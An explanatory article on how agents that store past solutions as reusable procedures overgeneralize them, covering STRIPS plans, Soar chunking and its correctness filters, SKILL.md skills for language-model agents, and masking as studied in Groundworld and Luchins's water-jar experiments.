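# Overgeneralization of Learned Procedures in Agents That Turn Experience into Reusable Skills

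## How agents turn past work into stored procedures

Some artificial agents save the solution to a problem and reuse it when a similar problem comes up. This stored knowledge of how to do something is called a procedure, and it can take the form of a rule, program code or written instructions. Reuse spares the agent from solving the same problem twice, but it also leads to a characteristic error called overgeneralization, in which the agent applies a procedure to a case that the original solution does not cover.

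People make the same error. Suppose a commuter starts a new job in July and finds that a side street past a school cuts ten minutes from the drive. The shortcut works every morning for six weeks and becomes a habit. When the school opens in September, parents' cars fill the street and the commuter loses twenty minutes. The shortcut had always depended on the school being closed, but the commuter's experience didn't show this because the school was closed on every one of those summer mornings.

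This problem has occurred in two groups of systems. The older group consists of rule-based planners and cognitive architectures. A cognitive architecture is a fixed set of memory, decision and learning mechanisms that programmers can use to build agents for many different tasks. The newer group consists of agents built on large language models. Since about 2023, these agents have stored their procedures as code and written instructions.

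### Rules, traces and compilation

In the older systems, a procedure is usually a production rule, an if-then rule that fires when its conditions match the contents of working memory. Working memory holds what the agent perceives, its goals and the intermediate results of its reasoning. Laird (2022), in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, gives the example of a robot with a rule that proposes moving forward when no obstacle blocks its path. When an object comes within range, the conditions stop matching and Soar, the architecture that runs the robot, withdraws the proposal. Facts that the conditions leave out don't affect whether the rule fires.

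When a Soar agent has no rule that determines what to do next, it works the problem out step by step in a separate workspace, for instance by looking ahead or by breaking the task into smaller ones. Compilation turns the record of those steps, called a trace, into a stored procedure that skips the original reasoning. In Soar, this procedure is a new production rule called a chunk. According to *Procedural Knowledge Learning*, a chapter of the Soar manual, a single chunk can replace hundreds of rule firings in some agents. A chunk can also fire in similar situations that the agent has never met, which is called transfer. Overgeneralization can occur during transfer because the learning mechanism must select which features of the first situation to keep as conditions.

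*Explanation-Based Learning* (Ellman, 1987) illustrates the choice with the card game hearts. A student watches a teacher who holds the queen, seven, four and two of hearts. Another player has led the eight of hearts, so the teacher has to follow suit, and plays the seven. The student reasons that hearts carry penalty points, so the teacher wants to lose the trick, and that high cards are a liability later, so the teacher should get rid of the highest card that is sure to lose. Because this explanation doesn't use the score, the number of the trick or the teacher's other suits, the student drops those facts and keeps the general rule that a player should play the highest card certain to lose any trick containing hearts.

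The student reasoned correctly, but the rule can still fail because the explanation behind it is incomplete. Many people play hearts so that a player who takes every penalty card scores nothing and everyone else is penalized instead. When an opponent is close to taking them all, the right move may be to win a trick with hearts in it, which goes against the student's rule.

### Why a procedure has to generalize at all

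An agent could avoid overgeneralizing by storing each solution with all its details, but it could then rarely reuse them. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972) faced this problem in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* with STRIPS, a planner for a mobile robot. In one STRIPS plan, the robot goes through door D1 from room R1 to room R2 and pushes box BOX1 back through the same door into R1. The plan is useful only if the robot often has to fetch that box from that room, so Fikes and colleagues thought it was probably not worth saving. They wanted to replace the constants (the names of particular doors, rooms and boxes) with parameters that can stand for any door, room or box.

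Mechanically replacing each constant with one blank can make a plan too general or too narrow. Suppose the second step is a special push that works only from R2 to R1. The first step must then end in R2, and a plan that allows any room there can take the robot to a room where the push is impossible. In the ordinary box-fetching plan, R1 is both the room where the robot starts and the room where the box ends up. Using one blank for both would force them to be the same room, though the plan doesn't require that. STRIPS therefore used the proof that each step's preconditions held to determine which blanks had to match and which constants had to stay.

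Even this let some bad plans through. The method generalized a plan for pushing two boxes to different places by replacing each box with a blank. The planner could then fill both blanks with the same box, and the plan implied that this box would be in two places at once. Fikes and colleagues fixed this by adding a condition that the first box stays where the robot put it only if the second box is a different one. The original problem had two boxes, so the condition had held without anyone stating it, as with the closed school.

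The opposite fault, over-specialization, produces procedures too narrow to reuse much. An arithmetic agent in version 9.4 of Soar learned 1,263 rules, many of them tied to particular digits. In version 9.6, which generalizes over the digits, the same agent learns eight, according to the Soar manual. A designer who wants reusable procedures has to let the system drop some details, which may include one that mattered.

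### How a language-model agent loads a skill

In a language-model agent, a large language model chooses at each step which tool to call or what to write next. Its closest equivalent to working memory is the context window, the limited stretch of text that the model can take in at once. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which organizes the literature on such agents' reusable procedures, describes a coding agent that has fixed the same kind of bug a hundred times but treats the next one as new, because what it worked out disappears with the context. Skills are meant to prevent this. A skill is a named package of instructions, code or both that the agent can load and follow.

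One format for such packages is a folder containing a file called SKILL.md. Under Agent Skills' *Specification*, the file opens with a name and a description of up to 1,024 characters, which should cover what the skill does and when to use it. At startup, the agent loads the name and description of every installed skill, using roughly 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) per skill. It reads the body of the file only after choosing the skill, and opens any other files only if the task requires them.

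Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) describes how an agent uses a PDF skill. The context window contains the user's request and the name and description of each skill, including the PDF skill. The model runs a command to read the PDF skill's SKILL.md. That file refers to a second one, forms.md, which has instructions for filling in forms, and the model reads this too before starting the task. The skill's folder also contains a script that extracts a form's fields. The agent can run this script without reading the script or the PDF into its context.

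Retrieval is the selection of a stored procedure for the current task. A production rule's conditions either match working memory or don't, whereas a language model judges whether a skill fits the task from a sentence or two of description. The model reads the body of the skill file, including any warning such as "not for scanned documents", only after it has selected the skill.

### The four parts of a skill

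Jiang and colleagues define a skill formally as S = (C, π, T, R).

- C is the applicability condition, C: O × G → {0, 1}. It takes what the agent observes (an element of O) and the agent's goal (an element of G), and returns 1 if the skill is appropriate and 0 if it is not.
- π is the policy, π: O × H → A ∪ Σ. Given the current observation and the history H of earlier observations and actions, it yields either an action from the set A or another skill from the library Σ. Written instructions, a program, a trained controller or a mixture can all serve as π.
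- T is the termination condition, T: O × H × G → {0, 1}. It returns 1 when the skill has finished, successfully or otherwise.
- R is the reusable interface: the skill's name, the parameters it takes and what it returns, so that the agent or another skill can call it.

They argue that a skill needs all four parts to work as a skill. Without C, nothing indicates when to use it; without T, nothing indicates when the caller should take over again; without R, nothing can call it; and without π, there is only a label. They add that many implementations compute C as a score between 0 and 1 and apply a threshold, and that C may sit outside the skill. In a SKILL.md package, C amounts to the description plus the model's reading of it.

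Let C* be the ideal condition, which returns 1 exactly when the procedure fits. A procedure is over-general if C = 1 and C* = 0 for some combination of observation and goal. The commuter's C was "a weekday morning, on the way to work", while C* also required that the school be closed. Over-specialization is the reverse, where C = 0 and C* = 1.

Nobody has C* written down, so designers need another standard. The Soar manual calls a rule over-general if it can apply in situations where the original problem-solving would never have occurred. It counts a chunk as correct only if the agent would reason its way to the same result with the chunk switched off. This test compares the rule with the reasoning it came from, and the hearts rule would pass. The test also needs reasoning that gives the same result each time, and Laird notes that chunking requires deterministic decisions for this reason.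 A language model may well reason differently on a second attempt, so the practical comparison for language-model agents is the no-skill baseline, which is the same agent's result on the same task without any skill.

Badhe, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills*, give a six-part definition that splits the role of C between two components. An activation condition determines when the skill loads, and applicability constraints specify where the procedure works. The distinction is useful because a skill overgeneralizes when it activates outside its constraints. Their formula for newly discovered skills sets the two equal, which is better read as a goal than as a description of what a few lines of metadata achieve.

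### Four kinds of failure

If a procedure's trigger is too general, the agent selects the procedure for tasks it does not fit. Agent Skills lists "Helps with PDFs" as an example of a poor description. If the skill behind it fills in forms, an agent could easily load it for a user who wants a contract summarized. The recommended alternative names the skill's functions, but it also tells the agent to use the skill when the user "mentions PDFs", which includes asking why a PDF will not print. The format has no separate field for tasks the skill should not be used for, so any exclusions have to go in the description.

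Over-general content is harder to spot because the procedure suits the task's topic and only some of its steps, defaults or values are wrong. Suppose an agent processes a batch of German invoices and writes an invoice skill that fixes value-added tax at the standard German rate of 19 percent. Any reasonable trigger would also fire on a French invoice, and the skill would compute the tax at 19 percent instead of the standard French rate of 20 percent. Restricting C to German invoices would prevent this error, but the agent could no longer reuse the skill's correct steps on French invoices. It would be better to change π so that the tax rate is a parameter, as the doors and boxes were in STRIPS.

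Masking occurs when a learned procedure gives a usable but worse answer and keeps the agent from finding a better one. For example, a driver with a reliable forty-minute route may never look up the train that takes twenty-five. Learning from traces makes masking more likely, because a trace shows a path that succeeded and contains nothing about paths the agent never tried. Ellman describes a program called LEX-II that learned which steps to apply in symbolic integration and counted a step as useful if it led to a solution, however long. Its designers could have required the most efficient solution, but the program would have had to reason about the entire search tree to prove that a path was the most efficient. Soar can also miss a better answer because it deliberates only when its rules fail to settle a choice, so it stops deliberating once a chunk settles that choice. C does not help, since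 it covers only whether a skill is appropriate in the current situation, not how the skill compares with the alternatives.

The remaining failure is what the older literature calls the utility problem, in which storing, matching or following learned procedures takes more resources than the procedures save. Ellman raised this possibility for Soar. Chunks reduce the number of decisions, but each decision may take longer because there are more rules to process, so the hard work may only have moved to another part of the system. In a language-model agent, much of the overhead is text. At 100 tokens each, 200 installed skills occupy 20,000 tokens before the agent has done anything, and a skill with several thousand tokens of instructions is not worth using on a task the model could finish in three steps. Jiang and colleagues also count the delay that retrieval adds, and consider how to balance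 delay against accuracy an open question.

### From STRIPS to SKILL.md

The generalized plans that STRIPS stored in 1972 were called macro-operators because the planner could use all or part of a sequence of actions as a single component of a new plan. Soar dates from the early 1980s and acquired chunking within a few years. ACT*, the psychologist John Anderson's 1983 theory of human cognition, had a similar mechanism called knowledge compilation, which collapsed a series of production rules into one. Its successor, ACT-R, appeared in the 1990s. PRODIGY, a planner from Carnegie Mellon University, began learning rules for choosing among possible steps in the late 1980s, and its designers had to deal with the utility problem directly.

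Voyager brought the idea to language-model agents in 2023. It plays the video game Minecraft, writes its skills as JavaScript functions, checks them by running them in the game, and retrieves them by comparing the new task with a stored description of each function. SKILL.md packages followed in 2025, and Anthropic published the format as an open standard on December 18. Over these five decades, the check on whether a procedure applies became steadily looser. STRIPS used a theorem prover, Soar required an exact match of conditions, Voyager compares two texts for similarity, and with SKILL.md packages a model judges from a short description.

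Agents can now also use skills they didn't create. A chunk normally served only the agent that had done the original reasoning, but anyone can use a folder of instructions. Jiang and colleagues report that ClawHub, a public registry of skills for the agent framework OpenClaw, grew to more than 10,700 skills within weeks of its launch. An agent that installs one of them gets the procedure without the trace, so it has no information about any condition the author didn't write down.

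## Soar: learned rules that leave out a condition

Soar records each rule that fires while the agent works on a problem, along with the facts that the rule matched. An agent that installs someone else's skill lacks this full trace. Soar builds every learned rule, or chunk, from the trace, but a chunk can still lack a condition it needs when the solution depended on something that no rule matched, such as the absence of a fact.

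### From impasse to chunk

In *Learning in Tele-autonomous Systems using Soar*, Laird, Yager and colleagues describe Robo-Soar, a Soar agent that lines up small blocks using a robot arm and an overhead camera. It starts with rules that propose legal moves and rules that predict their effects, but it has no rules for choosing which move to make. It learns such a rule in six steps.

1. The agent reaches an impasse, a point where its rules don't determine what to do next. Robo-Soar's rules propose several moves and give no reason to prefer one, so the impasse is a tie. An impasse also occurs when the rules contradict each other, reject every candidate or suggest nothing.
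2. Soar creates a substate, which is the separate workspace for solving the problem. The situation in which the agent got stuck is now the superstate. In the substate, Robo-Soar can ask a human for advice. It then simulates a move, and the moves that could follow it, on an internal copy of the scene.
3. A rule in the substate produces a result, which is any new information attached to the superstate. When the simulation that begins with "approach the block" reaches the goal, the result is a preference that ranks approaching as the best move.
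4. Soar traces backward from the result. It finds the rule that created the result and the facts that this rule matched. If one of those facts existed only in the substate, Soar goes on to the rule that created that fact, and so on.
5. The superstate facts at the ends of this trace become the chunk's conditions, and the result becomes its action. In Robo-Soar's chunk, the conditions are that approaching is possible, that the empty gripper is at a safe height above a block, and that the goal requires moving that block.
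6. Soar replaces the names of particular objects with variables, so the chunk applies to any block. The block's exact position is not a condition, because no rule in the substate tested it.

When a similar situation comes up, the chunk fires and creates the preference at once, so there is no impasse. Soar can learn a chunk from a single episode. According to *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022), ACT-R has to learn a rule several times before using it, and researchers who wanted Soar to match human learning closely had to modify it to require repetition too. In standard Soar, a chunk with a missing condition can misfire the next time its remaining conditions match.

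### Why an incorrect rule need not be over-general

An over-general rule fails the Soar manual's test of correctness because it can fire in situations where the original problem-solving would never have occurred. A rule that fires only in the right situations also fails if it produces a different result from the original problem-solving.

Suppose a reception agent sees three visitors in the lobby. A rule in the substate matches each visitor, but all three matches create the same note, "someone is waiting", which leads the agent to make one announcement. The chunk learned from this reasoning connects visitors directly to announcements, so it matches once for each visitor and the agent makes three announcements. The chunk isn't over-general, because the original reasoning would have occurred in this lobby too, but its output is wrong. The manual calls this disjunctive context conflation. To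 avoid it, Soar would need a single condition meaning "this visitor or that visitor or the other one", which chunking can't construct.

Random choice also leads to incorrect chunks, since chunking needs deterministic decisions. If an agent picks at random between two equally good operators (actions it can select), a chunk would make that pick permanent, and adding a condition wouldn't help.

Over-general rules are missing a condition, and a rule can be over-general even without variables. When chunking is off, Soar still builds temporary rules called justifications, which it deletes once their conditions stop matching. Their positive conditions name the exact objects that the agent dealt with. According to the manual, even a justification can be over-general if it omits the knowledge that led the agent to select an operator.

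### How a tested absence disappears

In an invented example, a cleaning robot stands outside room 12 and has to choose between cleaning it now and coming back later. Its rules don't settle the choice, so Soar creates a substate, where two rules are relevant. Rule B can fire only after Rule A has had an opportunity to fire.

- Rule A: if an exam notice hangs on the room's door, mark the room as busy.
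- Rule B: if the room is on the cleaning list and has no busy mark, prefer cleaning it now.

On Monday there is no notice. Rule A doesn't fire, Rule B does, and the preference for cleaning is the result. Soar traces back from the preference to Rule B and looks at what it tested. The cleaning list belongs to the superstate, so that condition goes into the chunk. The busy mark would have belonged to the substate, but there was no mark, so there is no fact to trace and no rule that created it. Soar drops the condition and replaces room 12 with a variable:

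- Chunk: if a room is on the cleaning list, prefer cleaning it now.

On Thursday the robot reaches room 30, where students are taking an exam and a sign hangs on the door. The chunk matches and settles the choice, so no impasse occurs, Soar creates no substate, and Rule A never marks the room as busy. The robot starts vacuuming during the exam. Without the chunk, it would have noticed the sign and waited.

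The result depended on there being no notice, but only Rule A mentions notices, and Rule A isn't in the trace because it didn't fire. To include the missing condition, Soar would have to find every rule that could have created a busy mark, work out why each one didn't fire, and add all those reasons as conditions. According to the manual, there is no clear way to do this in general.

Soar can keep a test for absence if the missing fact would have belonged to the superstate. For example, the robot's programmer could have Rule A mark rooms before any impasse arises. Rule B would then test for a mark in the superstate, and the chunk would include the condition "and the room has no busy mark". The published algorithm has had this restriction from the start. A footnote in *Chunking in Soar* (Laird, Rosenbloom and Newell, 1985) explains that a chunk includes a negated condition only if the object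 it refers to existed before the subgoal.

### Running out of options

In 1986, Laird, Rosenbloom and Newell presented a workshop paper on overgeneralization in Soar. *Varieties of Learning in Soar* (Steier, Laird and colleagues, 1987) summarized the paper's argument and said the group now believed it understood most, if not all, of the sources of overgeneralization.

They treat chunking as compilation, so a chunk is right only if its conditions include everything in the earlier situation that led to the result. Including everything is easy when the result depends only on rules that fired, but harder when the agent recognizes that it has finished because there is nothing left to do. In their example, the agent finds the highest number in a set by comparing each number with the highest so far and stopping when none remain. In Soar, a new impasse inside the substate signals that none remain,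 and a rule that detects this impasse returns the answer.

Suppose the set is 4, 9 and 6. The trace contains the comparisons showing that 9 is larger than 4 and 6, but it doesn't record that there are no other numbers. A chunk built from this trace could also match the set 4, 9, 6 and 12, and wrongly return 9. Steier and colleagues thought it might be logically possible to work out why no more rules fired and add those reasons as conditions, but they judged the computation intractable. The resulting chunk could also be slower than solving the problem again (the utility problem). Soar therefore left the conditions out, and the chunks were over-general.

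The current manual describes an indirect version of the same error. If a rule tests only that the agent has run out of options, the resulting chunk has no conditions, and Soar rejects it. The result still exists, though, and a later chunk that uses it will be over-general because its conditions don't include the fact that the agent had run out of options.

### Reasons for choosing an operator

Soar's designers traditionally assumed that preferences among operators affect only how quickly an agent finds an answer, so a chunk could safely omit them from its conditions. The manual describes two kinds of agent for which this assumption fails. In one, the rules that rank operators include part of the test for a correct answer. In the other, an operator has a "worst" preference, so the agent selects it only when no alternative remains.

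Suppose a maintenance agent has an operator for ordering a new pump and ranks it worst, below several cheap repairs. It tries the repairs in simulation, rules them out and orders the pump. The rule that places the order tests only that the pump is broken, so the chunk learned from this episode doesn't test whether the repairs were ruled out. It orders a new pump for every breakdown, including those a two-dollar seal would fix.

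Soar can add the missing conditions to a chunk by tracing back through the preferences as well as the rules that created the result, but the chunk becomes more specific and the analysis takes longer.

### Facts recalled from memory

In the 1980s, Soar stored all its long-term knowledge as rules. It now also has a semantic memory for facts and an episodic memory for past events. Chunks, the rules Soar learns, can be incorrect when they depend on either memory.

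One reason is that facts change. An agent might recall that a supplier closes at six, work out that a five o'clock order will arrive in time, and learn a chunk that places such orders. If the supplier starts closing at four, the agent can update its semantic memory, but the chunk stays the same. Soar normally treats a fact recalled into a substate as local to that substate, so the chunk has no condition that tests the closing time. Soar's learning mechanism also has no access to the reason for a retrieval. Semantic memory may return a fact because it is the most active one at that moment, and another fact may be more active in the same situation next week.

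The manual advises retrieving the fact into a higher-level state, where it can become a condition. But some programmers want the chunk to omit the condition. If an agent learns a task from spoken instructions, a chunk that requires the instructions to be in working memory is useless, since someone would have to repeat them every time. These programmers store the instructions in long-term memory and recall them into the substate, so that the chunk doesn't depend on them. They must then make the substate's rules also test the matching features of the real situation, or the chunk will be over-general.

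### Correcting the decision and leaving the rule

Steier and colleagues wrote that they were looking for ways to recover from overgeneralization where they couldn't prevent it. Chunking can't find and edit a faulty rule, because it only adds rules and doesn't analyze the contents of long-term memory. Laird (1988), in *Recovery from Incorrect Knowledge in Soar*, proposed correcting the agent's decisions instead. The faulty rule stays in memory and keeps firing, but new rules override it.

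Robo-Soar used this method when its operators gave it triangular prisms. It had learned to pick up cubes, which its gripper can grasp in two orientations. A prism slips out unless the gripper closes on the two vertical faces. In the overhead camera's image, a prism looks like a cube with a line down the middle, but none of the agent's rules tested for that line. So the chunk for approaching a block fired, the gripper closed, and the arm rose without the prism.

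This chunk was correct by the manual's definition, because without it the agent would have simulated the approach with rules written for cubes and reached the same conclusion. The error was in the knowledge that Soar compiled, so a perfect compiler would not have prevented it. Without a recovery method, Robo-Soar would have kept trying to pick up the prism indefinitely.

Recovery begins when the arm moves aside and the camera shows the block still on the table. General-purpose rules then force an impasse at every decision by proposing a dummy operator and ranking it both better and worse than the real ones. Soar can't resolve this contradiction directly, so it opens a substate, where the agent evaluates each move again. A human points out the relevant feature, here the angle between the gripper and the line on the block. The agent then learns a new chunk that ranks rotating above approaching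 when the gripper is above a block, out of line with it, and able to rotate.

The old chunk still ranks approaching as best, but in the order given in the current manual, Soar compares operators with each other before it considers "best" rankings. The comparison eliminates approaching before the old preference can take effect. On later problems, Robo-Soar aligned its gripper before approaching a prism.

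If the human only endorses the rotation, the preference for approaching will remain, so the agent must also evaluate the approach and find that it fails. If the human marks the approach as bad without naming a feature, the new chunk will be over-general too, making the agent avoid approaching in every situation.

Laird, Hucka and colleagues (1990), in *Correcting and Extending Domain Knowledge Using Outside Guidance*, applied this kind of correction to a block task with chunking as the only learning mechanism. Laird, Pearson and Huffman (1996), in *Knowledge-directed Adaptation in Multi-level Agents*, tested a later agent that could also find the relevant feature by trial and error. The test used a table with a light, a red button that controls the light and a green button that doesn't. An instructor told the agent to push the red button to turn on the light. The agent had no knowledge connecting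 the button to the light, so it guessed that pushing any button on the same table as a light would turn the light on. It was built to assume that the types of objects and their relative positions were relevant and that color was not.

When the agent later pushed the green button and the light stayed off, it searched for a plan that worked and compared it with the failed one. In the working plan, the agent pushed the red button, which was also the one on the left, so it had to guess whether color or position mattered. A wrong guess would lead to another failure and another correction. The instructor could prevent a wrong guess by telling the agent to think about color.

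An earlier version of the agent asked the instructor to confirm each guess before learning from it. The researchers dropped that step once the agent could recover from errors. This is sensible when a mistake only leaves a light off, but less so when the first mistake does damage. The researchers also gave the combined agent only enough knowledge for these simple examples, to prove that the approach was feasible. Error recovery starts when the agent fails to make progress, so it can't help when a learned rule gives a usable but inferior answer, as in masking.

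### Explanation-based behavior summarization

Soar's current learning algorithm, explanation-based behavior summarization (EBBS), works at an earlier stage, when the chunk forms. It was designed mainly to address over-specialization. The old algorithm recorded the facts that rules had matched, but not the variables and tests inside those rules. It could replace objects' internal names with variables, but it had no way to determine which other values mattered, so it kept them all.

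The arithmetic agent learned 1,263 rules with the old algorithm and eight with EBBS. One of the old rules handles a column with 0 above 7 when the top digits of the next two columns are 0 and then 5. It writes 3, the last digit of 500 − 7. The agent needs another rule for 500 − 8. The corresponding EBBS rule requires the top digit to be smaller than the bottom one, the next top digit to be less than one, and the top digit after that to be at least one. It covers borrowing across a zero for any digits and looks up the answer in the agent's table of subtraction facts.

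EBBS generalizes safely in this case because it records two things that the old algorithm didn't.

The first is identity, the set of all variables in the trace that refer to the same underlying object. Two variables share an identity if they have the same name within one rule, or if one rule creates a fact and another rule matches it. If two variables both match the number 3 but nothing in the reasoning connects them, they become separate variables in the chunk. STRIPS needed the same distinction to let a robot's starting room differ from the room where it left the box. EBBS also detects values that must stay fixed, so if a rule in the trace works only when a value is exactly 7, the chunk keeps the 7.

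EBBS also tracks constraints, which are limits that rules place on values, such as "less than 7" or "different from the other block". It stores each constraint with the identity it applies to, and if that identity appears in one of the chunk's conditions, EBBS adds the constraint there. The chunk can therefore keep constraints that rules tested only on intermediate facts in the substate, which never become conditions themselves. Without this step, the subtraction chunk would have variables in place of digits and no comparisons, so it would also match columns that need no borrowing.

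When a Soar rule can't express a constraint, EBBS makes the chunk narrower. Suppose one rule adds two numbers and another uses the total only if it is less than 5. A condition in a Soar rule can't contain a sum, so EBBS fixes both numbers at their original values. The chunk is correct but applies only to that pair. When a rule tests that a fact is absent from a substate, Soar does the opposite by default. It drops the test and keeps a chunk that may be too general. The Soar manual describes over-specialization as largely solved but warns that over-general rules can still form. EBBS chunks are more general, which may make a missing condition more harmful, since a rule that matches any digits has more chances to misfire than one that needs a 0, a 7 and a 5.

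### Protections and their costs

Soar's developers designed correctness filters to stop a chunk from forming if its trace contains a known source of error. Only one of these filters works in Soar 9.6.0, according to the manual and the reference page for the *chunk* command. The table lists this filter alongside the other protections, including those planned but not enabled.

| Source of error | Protection | Status | Cost in learning |
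|---|---|---|---|
| Absence of a fact in the substate | Filter that rejects the chunk | Available, off by default | Fewer chunks, and in some agents none |
| Reasons for selecting an operator | Tracing back through preferences | Experimental, off by default | Slower processing and more specific chunks |
| Reasons for selecting an operator | Filter that rejects the chunk | Not enabled | Would lose chunks that depend on such preferences |
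| Exhausted options | Special test that tells Soar not to build a chunk | Works if the programmer includes the test | No chunk for that result or for later results that depend on it |
| Several matches with one result | Filter that rejects the chunk | Not enabled | Would lose chunks that depend on the merged fact |
| Facts recalled from memory | Filter that rejects the chunk | Not enabled | Would lose chunks that depend on recalled facts |
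| Random choice of operator | Filter that rejects the chunk | Documentation conflicts | Loses chunks that depend on a random choice |

According to the manual, EBBS detects random choices and prevents the resulting rule from being stored. The command reference, however, lists this filter as not yet enabled and states that Soar currently allows these chunks, so anyone who relies on the filter may not be protected. The command reference also contradicts itself about whether tracing through preferences is on by default. Its summary of settings shows the option as on, but its explanation gives the default as off, as does the manual.

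The filter for absent facts is off because many tests for absence never affect whether the chunk is right, and the filter can't distinguish these from harmful ones like the cleaning robot's test for a busy mark. Switching it on stops all learning in agents that use such tests constantly. The manual calls the special test for exhausted options "a bit of a hack", and it protects only agents whose programmers included it.

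An agent that rejects a chunk has to solve the same subproblem again each time it comes up, which can take a lot of computation. Steier and colleagues report results for R1-Soar, an agent that reproduced about a quarter of a program for configuring VAX computers. When it repeated a task, chunks made the solution 20 to 200 times shorter. Chunks from one configuration task helped little on a different one. The benefit was therefore largest on repeats of the original problem, where a missing condition is least likely to matter.

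Chunking is off by default, and programmers can restrict it to particular states. They can also let questionable chunks form and inspect them afterward. Soar counts the chunks learned from reasoning that used recalled knowledge or tested for the absence of a fact in the substate, and it can halt the agent when it detects a problem. A separate tool lets a programmer step through the rule firings behind any recorded chunk.

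A more direct check would compare the chunk with the reasoning it replaced. The command reference describes a feature called record-utility, not yet implemented, which is intended mainly to measure how much work a chunk saves. When a chunk matched, Soar would hold it back, let the impasse occur and check whether the agent learned the same chunk again. It would flag the chunk if no impasse occurred or no duplicate formed. Soar would flag the cleaning robot's chunk outside room 30 because, with the chunk held back, Rule A would mark the room as busy and no duplicate would form.

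## Groundworld: a learned plan that hides a better one

Most faulty chunks in Soar lead to a plainly wrong action, such as vacuuming during an exam. Masking is harder to notice because the learned procedure still achieves the goal. Psychologists studied the same effect in people decades before Soar existed.

### Luchins's water jars

In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins published experiments on Einstellung, the habit of reusing a practiced method when a simpler one exists. His subjects had to work out how to measure an exact amount of water with three unmarked jars. In one problem, which the study *Mind the Trap* later reused, jar A holds 21 units, jar B holds 127, jar C holds 3, and the goal is 100. The solution is to fill B, then use it to fill A once (leaving 106 in B) and C twice (leaving 100). The formula is B − A − 2C.

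*On Some Factors Influencing Mechanization in Problem Solving* (Shulman, 1951) describes the rest of the procedure. After practicing on several problems that required the long method, subjects reached two critical problems that also had a short solution. With jars of 15, 39 and 3 and a goal of 18, the long method works, since 39 − 15 − 3 − 3 = 18, but so does adding 15 and 3. The next problem had only a short solution, to break the habit, and two more critical problems followed. A group of college freshmen used the long method in 77 percent of their solutions to the first two critical problems and in more than 60 percent of their solutions to the last two.

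In *Increased Practice with "Set" Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, Crooks and McNeil (2009) tested Luchins's belief that the amount of practice made no difference beyond the first problem. They gave 81 undergraduates between 0 and 40 practice problems. Of those with no practice, 76 percent used the short method on both of the first two critical problems, compared with none after ten practice problems and 7 percent after forty.

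Yet 79 of the 81 students got both problems right, so a teacher marking only the answers would have seen almost no sign of the habit. It produced wrong answers mainly on the problem that the long method can't solve. Of the students with no practice, 95 percent solved that problem, compared with 43 percent of those who had practiced forty times.

Sticking with the long method can be reasonable. Shulman argued that a practiced subject can apply it in a few seconds, while looking for a shortcut would probably take longer. He therefore designed a new experiment in which the short method saved real effort. Telling people to look harder helps some of them. According to Futility Closet's *The Einstellung Effect* (2022), more than half found the short solution when Luchins told them "Don't be blind." But in a 1950 abstract that Psychology Software Tools reprints, Abraham and Edith Luchins described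 their attempts to prevent or weaken the habit as mostly ineffective.

### Two plans that worked

In *On Masking Effect*, Tambe and Rosenbloom (1993) studied masking, the machine equivalent of Einstellung. They used a Soar agent in a simulation called Groundworld, a flat space with walls that block movement and sight. The agent has to reach a destination quickly without letting a pursuer catch it, and neither can see very far. When the two come within sight of each other, the pursuer gives chase. The agent hides behind a wall and plans a new route from there.

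In one example, the agent uses a map to plan a path to a hiding place, and chunking stores the plan as rules. Later it encounters the pursuer in a similar setting. The rules fire and send it to a hiding place like the earlier one, although another is closer. Without the rules, the agent would have used the map again to plan a path to the closer place. The agent still escapes, but it takes much longer to hide and so reaches its destination late.

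The other example concerns a long trip across Groundworld. Without knowing where the pursuer is, the agent plans the shortest route that stays away from the ends of walls, where the pursuer could surprise it before it had room to reach cover. The pursuer is too far away to matter on this trip, and chunking saves the route as a sequence of regions to pass through. On a later trip, the agent has met the pursuer and knows it is close to this route. The agent follows the saved route anyway, and the pursuer intercepts it. The agent gets away but loses time hiding and replanning. Without the saved route, it would have used what it knew about the pursuer's position to avoid that area.

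Like the cleaning robot's chunk, the route rule lacks a condition because the plan depended on the absence of something, in this case knowledge of the pursuer's location.

Tambe and Rosenbloom call this overgenerality with respect to the quality of the solution. The learned rule gives a plan that works wherever the rule applies, but in some of those situations the plan is poor. Both rules also fail the Soar manual's test of correctness, because without them the agent would have reasoned its way to a different plan.

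In Groundworld, the agent with compiled knowledge answers quickly, but its answer is worse. This is a little surprising because compilation adds no new knowledge about the world and only lets the agent reach its conclusions faster, so one might expect it to harm only speed, as in the utility problem. Overfitting, in which a system draws too specific a lesson from its examples, also makes answers worse, but Tambe and Rosenbloom classify it separately because an overfitted system has tried to learn something new. The Groundworld agent, by contrast, already had all the knowledge it needed to find the better plan.

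### No failure to learn from

Robo-Soar corrected its grip on prisms because the camera showed a block still on the table. Other systems of the period also repaired over-general rules after a failure in planning or execution. In Groundworld, the agent reaches its hiding place and the pursuer doesn't catch it, so no failure triggers a repair. The same problem arises when a skill replaces a better strategy that a language model would have used without it.

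Even an interception doesn't count as a failure, because interceptions are a normal part of Groundworld and the agent can usually hide if it has enough room. Capture does count as a failure, but waiting for it before learning anything would be very damaging to the agent.

People have similar trouble. *Overcoming cognitive set bias requires more than seeing an alternative strategy* distinguishes forced switches, where the known solution has stopped working, from optional switches, where it still works but something else might work better. Even young children are good at switching after feedback that their strategy has failed. When the old strategy still works, it can be hard to tell whether to switch, and the effort of searching for an alternative may outweigh the benefit.

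An agent could use the interception as a cue to review its route. It would then have to check whether a better route had been available, since this one may have been the only way through or the best choice for an agent that didn't know where the pursuer was. Tambe and Rosenbloom consider this option and point out its main drawback. The agent can learn from the review for later trips, but it has already lost time on this one.

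They regard masking as essentially unavoidable and try to limit the harm it does. Masking is sometimes harmless. If the pursuer is close behind, running at once to a distant hiding place may be better than stopping to look for a nearer one.

### Fixing the rule when the agent learns it

Clark and Holte named this effect "masking" in *Lazy Partial Evaluation* (1992) and wanted to eliminate it in Prolog programs. Prolog tries rules in the order they appear, so a programmer can put the best option first. Suppose a travel program lists "take the train" above "drive", and chooses "drive" for a trip during a rail strike. A learning method that prefers to reuse stored solutions will save "drive" as a shortcut and try it first, so the program will keep choosing it even after the strike ends.

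As Tambe and Rosenbloom describe the remedy, the system ranks learned and original rules together by solution quality when it learns. It then picks the highest-ranked rule that applies, so taking the train again ranks above driving. Clark and Holte's method also stores a generalized record of failed attempts. The stored results are then equivalent to the original definition of the goal and can replace it, whereas ordinary explanation-based learning only adds shortcuts to it.

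This works when the ranking stays the same, as it does in their Prolog system. In Groundworld, the better of two hiding places depends on where the agent is, so no fixed ranking of hiding plans would be right everywhere.

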